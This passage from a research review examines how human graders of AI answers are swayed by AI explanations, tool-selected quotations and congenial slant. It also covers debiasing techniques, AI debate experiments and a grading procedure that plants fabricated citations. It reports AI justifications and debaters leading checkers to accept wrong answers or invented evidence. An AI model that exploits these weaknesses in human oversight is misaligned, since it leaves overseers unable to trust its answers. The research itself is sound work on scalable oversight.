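| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.16 |

People given explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people given the article, although they were nearly as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The explanations mainly made them more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Most of the harm didn't show up in overall accuracy because most answers were correct.

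The comparison puts explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues told the second AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that it would check the answer. The second AI sometimes pointed out an error anyway. An AI told to look for faults might mislead people less.

The researchers also excluded responses from people who had not opened enough of the supporting material, so the experiment shows how well people judge a source once they look at it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) is relevant to whether they look at all. In that experiment, people fact-checking with an AI engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the answer than when they got only the usual links.

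### Quotations for paid raters

In a study closer to real grading, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind paid people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different raters different parts of its work.

The study focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. Raters working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw only the search results and quotations. This was the only format that reliably improved on working alone. When the assistant's verdict was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts were correct 84–86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than raters working alone.

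The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. By a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than working alone. A company that gives its graders such a tool would need to keep testing whether it helps.

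### Labels made with AI tools

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied preference labels. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, built a set of verified labels for training reward models. The team then relabelled the same pairs in other ways and measured how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
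|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Objective pairs have an uncontroversial better answer, as in many questions about facts, maths or code, while reasonable people might disagree about which answer is better in a subjective pair. The "retrieved examples" were up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled, not web pages. The system put these pairs in the AI's prompt, so the best result came from AI models imitating human graders.

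The verified labels were made in much the same way as this method's judgments. The annotators could consult search engines and leading chatbots, and they followed guidelines that AI models had drafted for each pair. The retrieved examples also came from the same verified collection. If the chatbots and the annotators relying on them both accepted an invented reference, that would count as agreement in the table. So 93% measures how well the AI models reproduced this team's decisions, and people without AI tools were at a disadvantage because they worked differently from the team.

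A separate test in the paper avoids that problem by comparing reward models trained on the different labels. Training on labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots, raised it to 74.2. This is better evidence that tools improve graders' work, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking up facts. The annotators also discarded pairs they could not decide and prioritized uncontroversial ones, which leaves out many of the questions where graders' values would matter.

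### Considering the opposite

People can also judge the same evidence differently without looking anything up. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 people to test whether imagining the other possibility reduces bias. One experiment concerned new evidence on social issues, and the other how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite easier to imagine. In both experiments, this led to less bias than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

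Someone reading a drug trial whose result they like could ask, "Would I trust this method if the drug had failed?" This gives them a specific check to make, unlike an instruction to be fair, which people who don't notice their bias may think they are already following.

Later studies have mostly applied the technique to other biases. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* had weaker results. Considering the opposite lowered some inflated ratings of a supplier by about half a point and left others unchanged. The reported effects would narrowly miss significance in a standard two-sided test.

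In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert told participants that a study they had read about was invented. They then had some participants write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion and gave others three such arguments ready-made. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that ready-made arguments, and training about the bias, outperformed an older technique in which people explain both possibilities before reading. People may therefore need someone to supply the opposing case. But these techniques help people stop believing a study after they learn it was invented, which is easier than noticing the invention.

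It is also unclear whether considering the opposite helps people tell genuine evidence from fabricated evidence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may split the difference between two possibilities, or become less certain and choose a middle answer. Either would make them stricter about all congenial evidence, genuine or fabricated. Considering the opposite might instead prompt people to look for evidence against a claim, as people in the selection task experiments did when they disliked a claim and chose the cards that could disprove it. But none of these studies measured whether people caught more fabrications.

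### Hiding or reversing the result

Having people judge a method before they see its result is a more reliable way to keep the result from affecting their view of the method. The students in the death penalty experiment could not have marked a method down for its finding if they had rated the method first. Journals judge registered reports this way.

For AI answers, an editor could remove the conclusion and give the grader each citation with a neutral question, such as "Does this paper exist, and does it cover rents in Berlin?" Hiding the slant is harder when the figure reveals it, as in "rents fell by 6%". A careful forger can also describe a flawless method, so graders who judge the method without seeing the result still need to open the source.

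A reversal test measures the effect of slant instead of removing it. Researchers make two versions of the same evidence, one supporting each side, and randomly assign each person to judge one. In *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies*, Ernst describes a similar test on 398 journal reviewers. Each received one of two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that the treatment was conventional in one and unconventional in the other.

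As in other experiments of this kind, graders might judge the two versions differently because of what they already know. Invented citations largely avoid this problem, because whether a paper exists doesn't depend on which side it helps. Graders' beliefs may still affect whether they look it up.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Taking the majority verdict of several raters cancels some mistakes, but it doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

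Community Notes on X goes further by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. The core of its published algorithm treats each rating roughly as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates viewpoints and slants from patterns in the ratings, so nobody has to be asked about their politics. If only people with one viewpoint like a note, the last term accounts for most of their positive ratings and the note's own helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note as helpful only if that score is high enough.

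Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. If 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one find a partisan note helpful, it gets 74 helpful ratings. If 70% and 60% find a more even-handed note helpful, it gets 68, so the partisan note ranks higher on a simple count. When the two camps count equally, the even-handed note ranks higher, with an average of 65% against 50%.

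Using this calculation on graders' labels would reduce the effect of biases that divide the graders, such as leniency towards statistics that help their own party, but it would not remove biases that both camps share, such as trust in confident wording or a preference for answers that agree with the user. If people on both sides accept an invented citation because its link opens a real journal page, their agreement makes the citation look better supported. The method also needs several graders with differing views to label each answer, and apparently no one has tested whether it can find fabricated evidence in AI answers.

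### Debates between AI models

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debates in which two AI models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, said whether a factual claim was true, questioned the AI over three rounds and then answered again. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated, citing reference sources. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

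| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 percentage points. That figure is the difference between their final scores with debate and with the single adviser, who made them less accurate. Both groups improved on their own first answers by about 7 points after a debate.

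When the single adviser argued for a wrong answer that the judge had already given, the judge kept that answer 81% of the time, which shows the danger of a congenial falsehood. Debate did not fully solve this problem. Judges who began with a wrong answer switched in 62% of debates if they had been unsure, but in only 33% if they had been very confident.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain. They ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a session with a single adviser. Some of the gain may be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing, since the debate group started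 below that level.

When the researchers combined judges' answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy but seemed, if anything, to lower Claude Sonnet 4's. This difference matters if companies replace human graders with AI judges.

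Debate may be most useful to people who can't easily look things up. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web, and showing them two opposing AI write-ups did not improve their accuracy. They did better with plain quotations. A debater can also invent evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave participants an AI argument for each answer and warned them in the instructions that an argument might contain a made-up fact and that a flaw in one did not prove the other right. Debate graders would need the same warning.

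### A grading procedure

A company could combine several of these remedies when it grades answers on a divisive subject such as rent control. It would first ask graders for their views in a survey separate from the grading.

1. Graders score factual support before they say which answer they prefer. For each citation, they record whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.
2. They open every cited source and copy out the sentence that supports the claim. The screen shows them passages from the source, with a link to the full text, but no AI verdict.
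3. For a random sample of answers, an editor hides which side the evidence supports. For another sample, the editor reverses the finding and gives each version to different graders.
4. The company plants invented sources in 400 other answers, half for rent control and half against, and gives both kinds to graders on both sides. A typical planted answer has three genuine sources and one invented one.
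5. The company compares how often graders miss congenial and uncongenial fabrications, and how often they reject genuine sources of each kind.

Suppose graders judge 200 congenial and 200 uncongenial planted answers, with these made-up results:

| Sources | Genuine accepted | Invented accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 96% | 30% | 2.28 | −0.61 |
| Uncongenial | 90% | 18% | 2.20 | −0.18 |

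Graders miss 12 percentage points more of the congenial fabrications than of the uncongenial ones, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. The true interval would be wider if a few graders made most of the mistakes. Graders tell real sources from fabricated ones almost equally well whether or not the source is congenial, so they can recognise a fabrication but accept sources more readily when they like the conclusion. If they miss fewer fabrications when the slant is hidden, the company has good reason to hide it more often. If they opened the invented sources and still accepted them, the company should look at what they copied out as support.

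The evidence for each step varies, and so does the cost.

| Step | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score factual support first | Separate scores alone did not significantly help Wu and Aji's crowdworkers; the effect of order is untested | A few more questions per answer |
| Open every source | Quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters until they had more practice; compulsory opening is untested | About 30–45 seconds per source with the text on screen, or 2–5 minutes if graders must search |
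| Hide the slant | Apparently untested with graders of AI answers | An editor's time for each sampled answer |
| Reverse the slant | Researchers use it to measure bias, but apparently not yet in this kind of grading | A second version of each sampled answer, and more graders |
| Plant fabrications on both sides | Researchers have planted errors for graders, but without comparing the graders' values | About 20 hours of grading for 400 answers, plus the writing |
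| Compare miss rates | Standard analysis, which finds a bias but does not correct it | A survey of graders' views and an analyst's time |

The times for opening sources come from Irons and colleagues' participants and Jain and colleagues' raters, who did somewhat different tasks. At the $12 an hour that Irons and colleagues paid, grading the 400 planted answers would cost about $240. Routine checking would cost far more. Checking two answers with four sources each would take roughly 4 to 6 minutes with the text on screen, and 20 to 35 minutes without it. The graders in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study had three or four minutes for the whole comparison.

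The company also has to remove the planted answers before training, or its reward model may learn from labels that favour them. It could send each remaining answer to a grader who dislikes the conclusion, but in this example that grader would wrongly reject 10% of the genuine sources.
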